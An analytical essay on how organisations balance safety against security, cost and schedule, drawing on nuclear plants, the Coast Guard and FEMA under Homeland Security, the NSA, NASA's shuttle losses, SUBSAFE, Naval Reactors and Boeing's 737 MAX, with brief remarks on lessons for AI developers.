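A locked door keeps intruders out of a building but can trap people inside during a fire. A better lock, such as one that always opens from the inside, often solves this. The problem is harder to solve for cockpit doors. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines fitted strong doors that pilots could lock against hijackers. The designers had planned for an attacker outside the cockpit. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used the lock, which worked as intended, to keep his captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard.

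Safety and security measures at nuclear power plants can conflict in many ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance on the problem, *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24, 2010), warns that barriers meant to delay attackers can also slow down firefighters and staff trying to leave, and that guards' firing positions may put vital equipment in the line of fire. Other measures serve both aims. The thick containment building keeps radiation in and attackers out, and backup cooling systems force an attacker to destroy several targets instead of one.

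The harder conflict is over information. If a pump fails at one plant, engineers at every similar plant should hear about it, because theirs may fail too. Aviation depends on this kind of sharing. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. By contrast, security staff who find a gap in a fence want as few people as possible to know until it is repaired. INSAG-24 therefore recommends openness for most safety information and secrecy for most security information, with exceptions in both directions. For example, engineers estimate which combinations of failures could cause a meltdown so that they can prevent accidents, but a saboteur could use those estimates as instructions, so INSAG-24 advises protecting the details.

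Safety and security staff also estimate risk differently. An engineer can count how often a type of valve has stuck, but an attacker chooses when to act and adapts to the defences, so past frequency is a poor guide to future attacks. INSAG-24 notes that security specialists mostly rely on judgement for this reason. A manager with one budget for both would often have to weigh a numerical estimate against a frightening scenario that has none.

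INSAG-24 still favours bringing safety and security together. It recommends a single management structure at each plant with final responsibility for both, and joint exercises in which guards and reactor operators practise for the same attack. Outside forces should normally consult the plant's operator before acting on the site. Countries may have one regulator or two, but two regulators need a way to check that their rules are compatible. This advice comes from experienced people and does not rest on a comparison of accident records at merged and separate organisations. It also does not support mixing safety with commercial aims, because it says regulators must be independent of anyone promoting nuclear power. The IAEA's safety experts wrote INSAG-24 with help from its security advisers, and the IAEA (2023) later published a joint report by the two groups.

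Researchers disagree about how far the two fields should merge. *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, a 2020 book edited by Bieder and Pettersen Gould, collects arguments on both sides. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, calls safety and security two sides of the same coin. Designers using her approach start from the loss they want to prevent and ask how the system could lose control, whether through error or malice. For the cockpit, they would ask how both pilots might become unable to reach the controls, which covers the hijacker and the rogue co-pilot. David Brooks and Michael Coole, who study security as a profession, emphasise how far the two fields have diverged. Leveson's argument is mainly about design and theirs about expertise, so an organisation could follow both by having different specialists analyse the same system together.

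### A new department with old duties

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and most of its 22 agencies joined it the following March. Many of them did work that had little to do with terrorism, such as collecting tariffs, rescuing sailors and helping people after floods. The case is unusually informative because Congress didn't move these agencies in response to a failure in their safety work, so their later results don't reflect the extra caution that usually follows an accident.

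Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, argue that the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security left agencies with fewer resources for their older duties, and that President George W. Bush wanted this. Bush first opposed a new department, then proposed one far larger than anyone else had suggested. In their view, he changed his mind partly to avoid losing a fight with Congress, but more because a large department would help him pursue domestic aims unrelated to terrorism. When a president moves an agency into a security department and gives it new security duties without enough new money, the agency has to take people and equipment from its older work. Regulation then weakens although nobody has repealed a law or announced a cut. They think the reorganisation also weakened security, and they see similar attempts at presidential control in earlier mergers,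 including Jimmy Carter's creation of the Energy Department.

The claim about resources is easier to check than the claim about Bush's motives. If the resource claim is right, older duties should lose resources after the merger, but lose less in agencies that received enough new money. In *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, Cuéllar applied the argument to the Coast Guard, the department's largest bureau. He wrote that reallocated budgets, new missions and the reorganisation were constraining its regulatory work, as a bipartisan group of legislators had feared when they tried to keep the Coast Guard out of the department.

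### The Coast Guard before and after 2003

Those legislators did win some protection. Section 888 of the Homeland Security Act lists eleven Coast Guard missions and classes six of them, including search and rescue and marine safety, as non-security work. It forbids the secretary of homeland security to reduce any mission substantially, keeps the Coast Guard intact, and has its head report directly to the secretary. It also requires the department's inspector general to review the Coast Guard's performance every year, with particular attention to the non-security missions.

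The Coast Guard gave the table's figures to the inspector general, who did not verify them. The hours are the time aircraft spent flying and boats spent under way. The hours come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2009)* (2010), and the rescue results come from its *Annual Review of Mission Performance United States Coast Guard (FY 2006)* (2008).

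| Fiscal year | Share of hours spent on security missions | Mariners in imminent danger whom the Coast Guard saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 41% | 84.2% |
| 2002 | 58% | 84.4% |
| 2003 | 62% | 87.7% |
| 2004 | 63% | 86.8% |
| 2005 | 57% | 86.1% |
| 2006 | 55% | 85.3% |

The biggest jump came in fiscal year 2002, which ended in September, two months before Congress passed the act. The Coast Guard was still part of the Transportation Department then, so the merger cannot have caused that jump, and the attacks caused most of the shift.

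It may still have helped to make the shift permanent. The security share fell after 2004 largely because the Coast Guard began reporting hours for marine safety and pollution control in 2005, not because the older missions recovered. Without those two missions, security still took about 61% of hours in 2006 and 60% in 2009. The same change affects the inspector general's statement that non-security hours in 2006 were 16% above their level before the attacks. For the non-security missions that the Coast Guard had reported all along, hours were 8% to 9% below that level.

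Even so, the Coast Guard might have kept these priorities in any department, because the Maritime Transportation Security Act, which Congress also passed in November 2002, required it to assess the risks to ships and ports and approve their security plans.

In 2003, the Coast Guard spent 22% fewer hours on search and rescue than it had earlier. Those hours rose in 2005, when Hurricane Katrina struck, but in 2009 they were about 30% below the earlier level. Yet the Coast Guard saved a larger share of endangered mariners in every year from 2003 to 2006 than in 2001. GAO's *Coast Guard Programs* (2004) found that results held steady or improved in seven of the eight programmes it examined, although most non-security programmes had lost hours. Coast Guard officials credited better technology, intelligence and cooperation with other agencies, but had little data to support this.

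Several less flattering explanations are possible. Rescue hours depend partly on how many people call for help. They also leave out the time staff spend listening for distress calls, as the DHS Office of Inspector General's *FY 2003 Mission Performance United States Coast Guard* (2004) points out, so a 22% fall in hours need not mean a 22% fall in effort. A boat on harbour patrol can also answer a nearby distress call, so some hours recorded as security may have included rescue work. Weather and the severity of each emergency affect the results too. The share of mariners saved fell by more than two percentage points between 2003 and 2006. Coast Guard officials attributed the missed target in 2006 partly to delays in a new communications system, and said that private towboats were handling more of the easy cases and leaving the difficult ones to the Coast Guard. The agency then adopted a new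 measure, so its results of about 77% for 2008 and 2009 are not comparable with the earlier ones.

GAO's *Coast Guard* (2005) says that reviews in 2001 had found readiness declining at rescue stations, before new security duties complicated efforts to reverse the decline. By 2005 readiness was improving.

Marine safety is harder to judge because inspectors do most of the work on foot, so it isn't counted in the hours logged by boats and aircraft. The five-year average of deaths and injuries fell from 1,651 in 2001 to 1,277 in 2005. It rose to 1,400 in 2006, but by then the Coast Guard had started to include recreational boating. A five-year average is also slow to show change, and the 2005 figure still included two full years before the merger. Later figures do not suggest that safety got worse either, as the average for commercial mariners fell from 494 in 2008 to 475 in 2009.

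Inspectors' experience may have been a better early indicator. In 2004 the inspector general warned that the Coast Guard needed experienced staff to approve security plans while its level of experience was falling. In 2007 James Card, a retired vice admiral, reviewed the marine safety programme and heard from the shipping industry that the programme's expertise had suffered as the Coast Guard turned to security. Shipping companies have an interest in how inspectors treat them, but they were complaining that inspectors had too little expertise, not that they were too strict.

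The Coast Guard's budget fits Cohen and colleagues' mechanism poorly because the agency received new money with its new duties. Its operating budget grew by 32% after inflation between 2001 and 2003. But its staff grew by only 9% while the total hours of its boats and aircraft grew by 39%, so much of the extra work fell on existing crews and ageing ships. In 2006 its largest patrol cutters were fully fit for their missions only 43% of the time. After automatic spending cuts took about $200 million from its accounts in 2013, the vice commandant told Congress that funding had contributed to missed targets, according to The Day's *Budget cuts leave Coast Guard short of performance targets* (2013).

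These figures also go against Biber's prediction that agencies neglect the goal that is harder to measure. The Coast Guard could count the sailors it saved but had no measure of results for port security until 2005, yet its port security hours grew more than twelvefold by 2003. It seems a shocking event can override the usual advantage of measurable goals, at least for a few years.

Section 888 was a weaker protection than it appears because it barred reductions only after the transfer, by which time rescue hours had already fallen. It also relied on outsiders seeing the figures, but the DHS Office of Inspector General ended its annual reviews with fiscal year 2013. According to the trade publication HSToday, GAO found that the Coast Guard had not released its annual performance report to the public since 2011. Coast Guard officials said the department had decided to limit the number of performance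 goals it shared publicly.

### The disaster agency and Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had struggled with similar conflicts as an independent agency. President Carter created it in 1979 by combining several bodies responsible for civil defence and disaster relief, and in the 1980s it put much of its effort into preparing for nuclear war. It responded so slowly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 that some members of Congress wanted to abolish it. Its next director, James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in Arkansas, refocused the agency on disasters of every kind, and its reputation recovered while it remained independent.

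FEMA joined the new Department of Homeland Security in March 2003. In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people along the Gulf coast. Thousands of people waited for days without enough food or water. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, resigned two weeks after the storm and later told Congress that the department had treated natural disasters as an afterthought.

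Other evidence supports part of Brown's claim, although he had an interest in blaming the department. The department had given another office control of important grants that help states prepare for disasters. The Senate committee that investigated the response concluded that this had eroded FEMA's relationships with state and local officials. GAO found that almost three-quarters of the department's grants for emergency workers in 2005 went to programmes aimed explicitly at terrorism. Twelve of the government's fifteen planning scenarios were attacks. Between 15% and 20% of FEMA's posts were vacant when the storm arrived.

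The merger also put another layer between FEMA and the president. Brown said he had dealt directly with the White House during the storm because going through the secretary would have wasted time. The Mercatus Center, a research institute that favours free markets, argues that the new layers and overlapping oversight also changed how much influence Congress had over the agency. Perrow (2006), a sociologist known for his work on accidents in complex systems, criticised the whole reorganisation in *The Disaster after 9/11*.

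Defenders of the merger can point to failures that had nothing to do with it. Floodwalls designed by the Army Corps of Engineers collapsed, and no disaster agency could have kept the water out. New Orleans issued its mandatory evacuation order less than a day before the storm hit and had no adequate plan for residents without cars. Brown had little experience managing disasters before he joined FEMA, but a president can appoint an inexperienced director to an independent agency too. The Senate committee also found that FEMA had never built the capacity to handle a catastrophe on this scale, even before the merger.

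FEMA's record in other hurricanes helps to separate these explanations. It failed after Andrew when it was independent, so independence does not guarantee a good response. It responded much better in 2004, when four hurricanes hit Florida in six weeks and it had been in the department for over a year. But Florida had a strong emergency service of its own, and none of those storms flooded a major city. The merger probably damaged FEMA's preparation with the states, but leadership, local planning and the failed floodwalls seem to explain more of what went wrong in New Orleans.

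Congress considered making FEMA independent again but kept it in the Department of Homeland Security. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of October 2006 returned most of the preparedness work to FEMA and barred the secretary from substantially reducing the agency's functions, much as section 888 had done for the Coast Guard. The law also requires the head of FEMA to have emergency management experience and makes that person the president's main adviser on the subject, who may make recommendations to Congress after informing the secretary.

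These protections let FEMA bypass the secretary, but they do not stop the secretary from controlling its spending. In June 2025 Secretary Kristi Noem began requiring her approval for contracts and grants above $100,000. FEMA officials told reporters that this had slowed the response to floods in Texas the next month, but Noem denied it. Later that year a House committee approved a bill to take FEMA out of the department.

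### One agency that both fixes and exploits flaws

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into computers, and also protects the government's own systems. These two security jobs can conflict when NSA finds a flaw in widely used software. Its defensive staff want the manufacturer to repair the flaw, but its intelligence staff may want to use it, and every user of the software stays exposed while they use it.

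In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about NSA surveillance, President Obama appointed a review group of five outside advisers. That December, the group recommended moving the NSA's defensive directorate into a separate agency within the Defense Department. It saw a conflict of interest between surveillance and defence, and worried that companies had little reason to trust security advice from an organisation that might prefer their products to stay vulnerable. News reports that year had suggested that the NSA deliberately weakened an encryption standard.

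In February 2016 the NSA's director, Michael Rogers, announced that the agency would instead combine its defensive and intelligence directorates in a single operations directorate. People who break into foreign networks know which defences fail in practice, and those who watch foreign hackers can warn defenders about new tools within hours. Both jobs also need the same scarce mathematicians and programmers. This is Thompson's argument for grouping people who pass work back and forth.

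The case for separating defence from intelligence work rests on incentives. A stolen foreign document may reach the president's desk the next morning, while preventing a break-in leaves nothing to show, so a leader responsible for both will find it easier to reward the intelligence work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Separation should also make it easier for outsiders to share their weaknesses. The same concern would apply to an AI developer giving test results to a body such as the UK AI Security Institute if that body worked for an intelligence agency.

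A flaw in Microsoft Windows shows how much can depend on such decisions. According to the *Washington Post*, NSA exploited the flaw for more than five years with a tool called EternalBlue, and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft issued a repair in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when attackers used the flaw to spread the WannaCry program and disrupted hospitals across England. The 2016 merger was not to blame, because NSA had kept the flaw secret mostly while it still had a separate defensive directorate. Having that directorate under the same director had evidently not been enough to get the flaw repaired. The review group could cite this as a reason for a separate agency, and Rogers could reply that merging the directorates gave up very little protection.

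NSA makes some of these decisions with other departments. In a process led by the White House, their officials decide together whether to tell manufacturers about flaws the government finds. This puts a judge above the two sides, in line with Dewatripont and Tirole's theory, but NSA runs the process's secretariat and knows the most about many of the flaws.

In 2019 NSA partly reversed course by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate, which again gave its defensive work a visible leader but kept that work inside the agency. Britain had chosen a similar design in 2016, when it opened the National Cyber Security Centre as a public-facing part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency. In January 2020 NSA reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft and took public credit. We can't tell whether NSA now discloses a larger share of the flaws it finds, because the number it withholds is secret.

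## What accident inquiries found about safety staff and production pressure

After a fatal accident, investigators can read emails, listen to recordings of meetings and question managers under oath. They can find out whether anyone responsible for safety was present when managers made a decision, and whether that person objected. Budgets and programme ratings don't include this information. NASA lost two space shuttles 17 years apart, and both inquiries examined its safety staff closely.

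### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because rubber seals called O-rings failed in cold weather. During a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center the evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

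The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference before the launch. The team that made the main decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either. After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

NASA's safety staff mostly worked for the people they were supposed to check. At Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to supervisors responsible for preparing the shuttle for flight. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency, but only two of his 20 staff worked on shuttle safety, one for a quarter of the time and the other for a tenth. Marshall's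 safety workforce was also shrinking while the number of flights grew, apparently because managers thought routine flights needed less checking.

The commission thought a stronger safety office could have prevented the accident well before the teleconference. The shuttle's first nine flights had only one case of O-ring trouble in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight through the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the flights had it. Marshall already had the data, but nobody compiled the cases and looked for a trend.

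Safety staff were partly to blame. In 1983 the director of safety at Johnson Space Center proposed a rule change that ended most reporting of booster problems to the managers of the whole shuttle programme. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system. A fully independent safety director could have made the same mistake.

### Columbia

The Challenger commission recommended a safety office whose head would report to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA opened an office in July 1986 but did not give its head that authority, and safety staff at the space centres still depended on the programmes for money. GAO reported in 1990 that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation. GAO wanted NASA to fund safety centrally, but NASA had not done so by the time it lost a second shuttle.

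On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how the shuttle programme "bought" safety work from the space centres, so its budget determined how much checking it received and paid the people who did it. The head of the shuttle safety division at Johnson Space Center was also the programme's safety manager and represented NASA headquarters at important reviews, so before each launch he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

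During Columbia's final mission, safety staff belonged to both the team that assessed the foam strike and the group of managers who ran the mission, but they said very little in either. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed their silence on a lack of independent resources. They could not carry out detailed analyses, so they had to accept the programme's conclusions or argue with people who almost always knew more. Dewatripont and Tirole's theory predicts this result when one of two opposing advocates has much less access to evidence than the other.

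Engineers studying the foam strike asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Shuttle managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the crew was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The board thought NASA had reversed the burden of proof, since managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe. Other engineers exchanged worried emails about the damage, but the emails did not reach the managers running the mission.

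The board's report supported separating safety staff from the programme, but it also complained that the specialists who analysed hazards across the whole vehicle were too far removed from mainstream engineering to influence the shuttle's design. NASA's safety staff depended on the programme for their pay, yet were too distant from its engineers to be much help. BP's design after Deepwater Horizon, by contrast, had experts work among the engineers but answer to someone else.

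### How NASA changed the board's design

The Columbia board recommended putting a new technical authority in charge of the shuttle's engineering standards. Only this authority could grant waivers to those standards. It would also decide which unexpected events counted as problems and independently check that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct control over the shuttle's safety staff.

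The shuttle programme had become used to granting waivers. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

NASA took its first version of the technical authority from the Navy. It appointed Walter Cantrell, a retired rear admiral, to help set it up, according to SpaceNews. The authority belonged to named engineers called warrant holders, each responsible for a particular system or technical subject. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) describes private complaints that the warrant holders were taking too long to evaluate the risks of the first flight after Columbia. Wayne Hale, who chaired the mission management team,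 praised their "serious independent engineering evaluation" and thought it would help keep managers on track. Hale was speaking to a reporter about a reform NASA had promised to make, so his praise deserves limited weight, but the complaints suggest that the warrant holders were not simply approving everything they reviewed.

NASA soon moved away from warrant holders. Its *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* explains that the agency adopted a design closer to the one already used at its Goddard centre, which balances project management, engineering and safety. The Columbia board had recommended that one body, funded from headquarters, own every technical requirement and waiver. The authority now has three branches (engineering, safety, and health), though NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* presents them as carrying out the board's recommendation. In the later design, the engineering and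 safety authorities on a project take disagreements to the director of their space centre, who does not manage the project. A safety officer paid by the project can assist them but does not hold the authority.

The most public test of NASA's new arrangement came in June 2006, when the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some foam-covered parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, heard their reasons and decided to launch anyway. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the two officials did not try to stop him. Discovery landed safely. The new arrangement had not given the safety staff a veto, but it had brought a safety disagreement to the top of the agency before a launch, which had not happened with Challenger.

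The shuttle flew 22 times after the Columbia accident without another loss. However, NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, so even if safety had not improved, it had a 68% chance of completing 22 more without a loss.

In May 2026 NASA rearranged these roles again, announcing that its associate administrator, who oversees the directors of the space centres, would also be its chief engineer (NASA, 2026). The directorates that run its missions now report to the administrator. NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer* still describes programme and technical authority as separate roles, and the chief engineer does not directly manage the missions. But engineers who dispute a decision now appeal through centre directors to an official who has much of the responsibility for running the agency. The administrator said he wanted the reorganisation to "accelerate mission delivery" (SpacePolicyOnline,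 *NASA Announces Major Reorganization*, 2026). If he judges the associate administrator mainly on speed, the chief engineer will have the same conflict that the Columbia board wanted to remove.

### The Navy's submarine safety programme

The Columbia board's model for a technical authority came from an earlier disaster. On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause, but it believes that a failed pipe joint flooded the engine room, spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks. During Thresher's last shipyard stay, workers had used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, but only where testing would not delay the ship. About 14% of the tested joints were below standard,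 which implied that the ship had more than 400 faulty joints.

Two months later the Navy created a programme called SUBSAFE, which Sullivan (2003) explained to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. SUBSAFE covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it surface after flooding. Other programmes cover fires, weapons and the reactor.

Three groups at the Navy's headquarters for ship design and maintenance share responsibility for submarine safety. A programme manager controls each submarine's cost and schedule and must make sure the submarine meets the safety requirements. The technical authority writes those requirements, and only its engineers can approve an exception. A separate safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does work under it, including shipyards, contractors and headquarters itself.

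Suppose a submarine is due to begin sea trials on Monday, and on Friday nobody can find the test record for a weld in a seawater pipe. The welder is experienced and remembers doing the test, but under SUBSAFE the submarine still cannot be certified without written evidence. The programme manager can have the weld retested, replace it, or ask the technical authority for an exception, but he cannot grant the exception himself to protect the schedule.

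When the evidence is complete, the programme manager presents it to a senior official for certification, with representatives of the technical authority and the safety office in the room. All three have to agree, and any of them can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. The official also has to hear any dissenting opinions. If the submarine passes, it goes to sea for trials, and a second review follows before the Navy allows it to operate without restrictions.

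The groups in SUBSAFE had different duties and could each say no, but some of them shared a boss. In 2003 the safety office and the technical authority's representative both belonged to the Navy's Undersea Warfare Directorate, whose head certified submarines coming out of major maintenance. The executive in charge of submarine programmes certified new submarines. This arrangement fits Lawrence and Lorsch's evidence that specialists can keep distinct outlooks and work closely together within one organisation. It also shows that stop authority does not require a separate organisation.

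### What the loss record shows

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat, an average of one every three years. By the time Sullivan testified in 2003, it had lost only one more, and had never lost one with SUBSAFE certification. The uncertified submarine was Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard.

At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, so luck cannot explain the difference. But the comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because submarines were already becoming safer. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost three submarines in accidents: Cochino to a battery explosion, Stickleback to a collision, and Thresher. At that rate, it would have lost about seven more by 2003, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 1%. SUBSAFE's record still looks good, but of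 those three submarines, only Thresher seems to have sunk in the way SUBSAFE aims to prevent. One such loss in nearly 18 years is not enough to establish a rate for comparison.

Sullivan also told Congress that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss of Scorpion. He may be right, but investigators have never agreed on what sank it, and he was responsible for the programme's technical requirements. The Navy also improved safety after Thresher by redesigning the system for emptying ballast tanks in an emergency and changing how crews responded to a reactor shutdown. Some of those changes might have happened without a separate audit office or a formal technical authority.

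SUBSAFE's success also made its staff careless. In the mid-1980s, audits and a review by senior engineers found that staff had begun to treat the programme's standards as goals instead of firm requirements. The loss of Challenger made the review more urgent. The Navy had created the independent safety and quality office in 1985, more than 20 years after SUBSAFE began, so the three-way arrangement that the Columbia board admired was partly a later correction to the original programme.

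A programme based on written evidence also depends on the evidence being true. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to falsifying strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls over more than 30 years. The audits had missed this, and the foundry discovered the altered records only in 2017, when another employee looked at her test cards. No submarine is known to have failed because of the castings.

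### One director for performance and safety

Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, seems to contradict the argument for separation. Its director is responsible for both the reactors' performance and their safety. In *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, the then director told Congress that safety there is "mainstreamed" and does not belong to a separate department that imposes its views on everyone else. Bowman had held the job for more than seven years and was only the third successor to Hyman Rickover, who founded the organisation in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years.

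The Columbia board nevertheless used Naval Reactors as an example of separation, because the Navy keeps technical authority apart from the managers of its ships. Both descriptions are accurate. Naval Reactors integrates safety and performance internally, because the people who design a reactor are also responsible for its safety. But the fleet operates the ships, and other offices manage the shipbuilding programmes. A shipbuilder who is running late cannot overrule the director of Naval Reactors, and the director does not lose his job if a ship is late. If an AI developer put safety under a head of research who also answered for launch dates, it would copy the integration without the separation.

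Long tenure probably helps. By law the director serves for eight years and holds senior positions in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Someone who stays that long will probably have to deal with the results of a careless decision, whereas a manager on a two-year posting may leave them to a successor. Staff also stay for a long time. Bowman's section heads had spent an average of more than 25 years in the programme, and an engineer who designed a component could expect to be responsible for it once it was in service. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, having to live with the consequences makes safety work somewhat more rewarding, even though nobody measures it well.

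The director also has to understand the technology. Bowman had commanded a nuclear submarine, and nearly all his managers were engineers or scientists. When his staff disagreed, they presented both sides to him directly. Advocates are useful only if the person deciding between them can judge their arguments. A chief executive with no technical background might have to rely on whichever side sounded more confident.

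Bowman learned of safety problems as they happened, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*. His headquarters had only about 380 people, and about 50 people there and in the field reported to him directly. He received a copy of every recommended action before it went out, and the captains of nuclear ships had to write to him about their reactors. A company with thousands of engineers and a new product every few weeks would struggle to work this way.

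Staff considered cost and schedule only after they had decided which solutions were technically acceptable. If none fitted the budget, Bowman said, Naval Reactors asked for more time or money. That is much easier for an organisation with a single powerful customer, no competitors and a long record of getting what it asks for.

Even Naval Reactors, the best-known example of integrated safety, had a small group of full-time safety analysts to check that the integration was working. They watched for signs that the other engineers were growing used to dangers, kept records of past problems and compared methods with civilian regulators.

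By 2003, the Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident. That record alone does not show that the Navy is safer than other operators. American civilian power plants with water-cooled reactors, the type the Navy uses, had suffered one partial meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 3,000 reactor-years by then. At the same rate, the Navy would have had about a one in six chance of no accidents over its 5,500 reactor-years. Naval reactors are also smaller than civilian ones and have different designs and duties, so the comparison is only a rough one.

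Bowman quoted Rickover's warning to anyone hoping to copy just one feature of the programme: "Each element depends on all the others." Rickover had an interest in making his organisation seem hard to imitate, but he may have been right. We have only one case to study, and it combined long tenure, technical leaders, a short chain of command and long-term funding, so we cannot tell which of these the organisation could do without.

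### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The 737 MAX inquiries examined a different arrangement, in which the regulator's representatives worked for the company they were checking. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

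The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost its legal duty to promote aviation in 1996. It has far too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some employees of manufacturers to approve designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers itself and deal with them individually, but in 2009 it moved Boeing to a system in which the company selected and managed them. They still did much the same work among the same colleagues, but Boeing had gained more of the authority over them.

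In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of those who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the US House transportation committee, which published the figures in its final report on the 737 MAX in September 2020. They are some of the best evidence on how staff with two loyalties experience the conflict, because Boeing collected them before either crash. But the survey did not measure how often pressure changed a decision, and it had no comparable figures from before 2009, so we cannot tell whether the new reporting line made the pressure worse.

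In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the new software activated wrongly, and he judged the result potentially catastrophic. The House committee found that several of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but it found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. The committee also described FAA managers who sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts, so a completely external reviewer might have been overruled as well.

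Other inquiries disagreed about delegation. In October 2019 an international group of aviation regulators reported that the FAA had not known enough about the software and that there were signs of undue pressure on Boeing's authorised employees. In January 2020 a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded that the delegation system was effective and the FAA should keep it. The two groups agreed about many of the facts but asked different questions. Their conclusions are compatible if delegation has worked well for most aircraft but failed for this one.

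A committee of Boeing's board concluded that the company's reporting lines were also part of the problem. Most engineers answered mainly to the business leaders of their aircraft programme, who were also responsible for cost and delivery dates. In September 2019 the committee recommended that all engineers report through the chief engineer, who would report to the chief executive. It also proposed a product safety organisation that would investigate complaints of undue pressure. The head of that organisation would answer to both the chief engineer and a new safety committee of the board. Edmund Giambastiani, who chaired the committee that made these recommendations, was a retired admiral who had commanded nuclear submarines, so he may have brought some of the Navy's ideas to Boeing.

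Boeing adopted these changes. They resemble the independent engineering line that Hopkins recommends, and the link to the board fits the finding that banks did better in the financial crisis when their risk officers reported to directors. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each new company employee who would act on the agency's behalf, made it illegal for companies to interfere with these employees, and ordered an expert panel to review how the system was working.

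In 2021, the FAA questioned a small sample of Boeing's authorised employees, and 35% described pressure from managers or difficulty being open with the agency. The expert panel conducted more than 250 interviews and reviewed over 4,000 pages of company documents. It reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other staff had very different views of Boeing's safety culture, and that many employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation.

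The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of reporting lines had reduced the opportunities to interfere with or punish the employees who acted for the FAA. But managers could still retaliate against them through pay and through the rankings that decided who would lose work in a downturn.

In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, the cover over an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts and not replaced them, and blamed poor training, guidance and oversight. This is weak evidence against the 2019 changes to engineers' reporting lines, because the mistake happened on the production line, not in the design office. It does show that a company can strengthen safety in one department while people in another still work under pressure to deliver.

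### How far to trust the inquiries

Inquiries can explain how a decision came about, which statistics cannot. Carrigan's ratings show that agencies with mixed duties tend to do worse, but not what their staff do when a warning arrives. The Columbia board could trace a request for pictures from the engineers who made it to the managers who refused it. It could also distinguish safety staff who were absent from those who attended but lacked the means to disagree.

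But investigators already know the outcome. Foam had come off the fuel tank on more than 80% of the 79 shuttle missions with good pictures, and every one of those shuttles before Columbia had survived, so foam loss was familiar to managers in 2003. They should still have had pictures taken of Columbia, because a familiar event can be dangerous and the pictures would have taken little effort by comparison. However, the warning was much harder to pick out from thousands of other listed hazards than the report makes it seem.

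Inquiries also study only the decisions that went wrong. The shuttle flew 87 times between Challenger and Columbia without losing a crew, and NASA's safety offices depended on the shuttle programme throughout. If investigators had examined those flights as closely, they would probably have found safety officers who stayed silent and rushed decisions there too. Dependence on the programme may have made an accident more likely, but the inquiries cannot show by how much.

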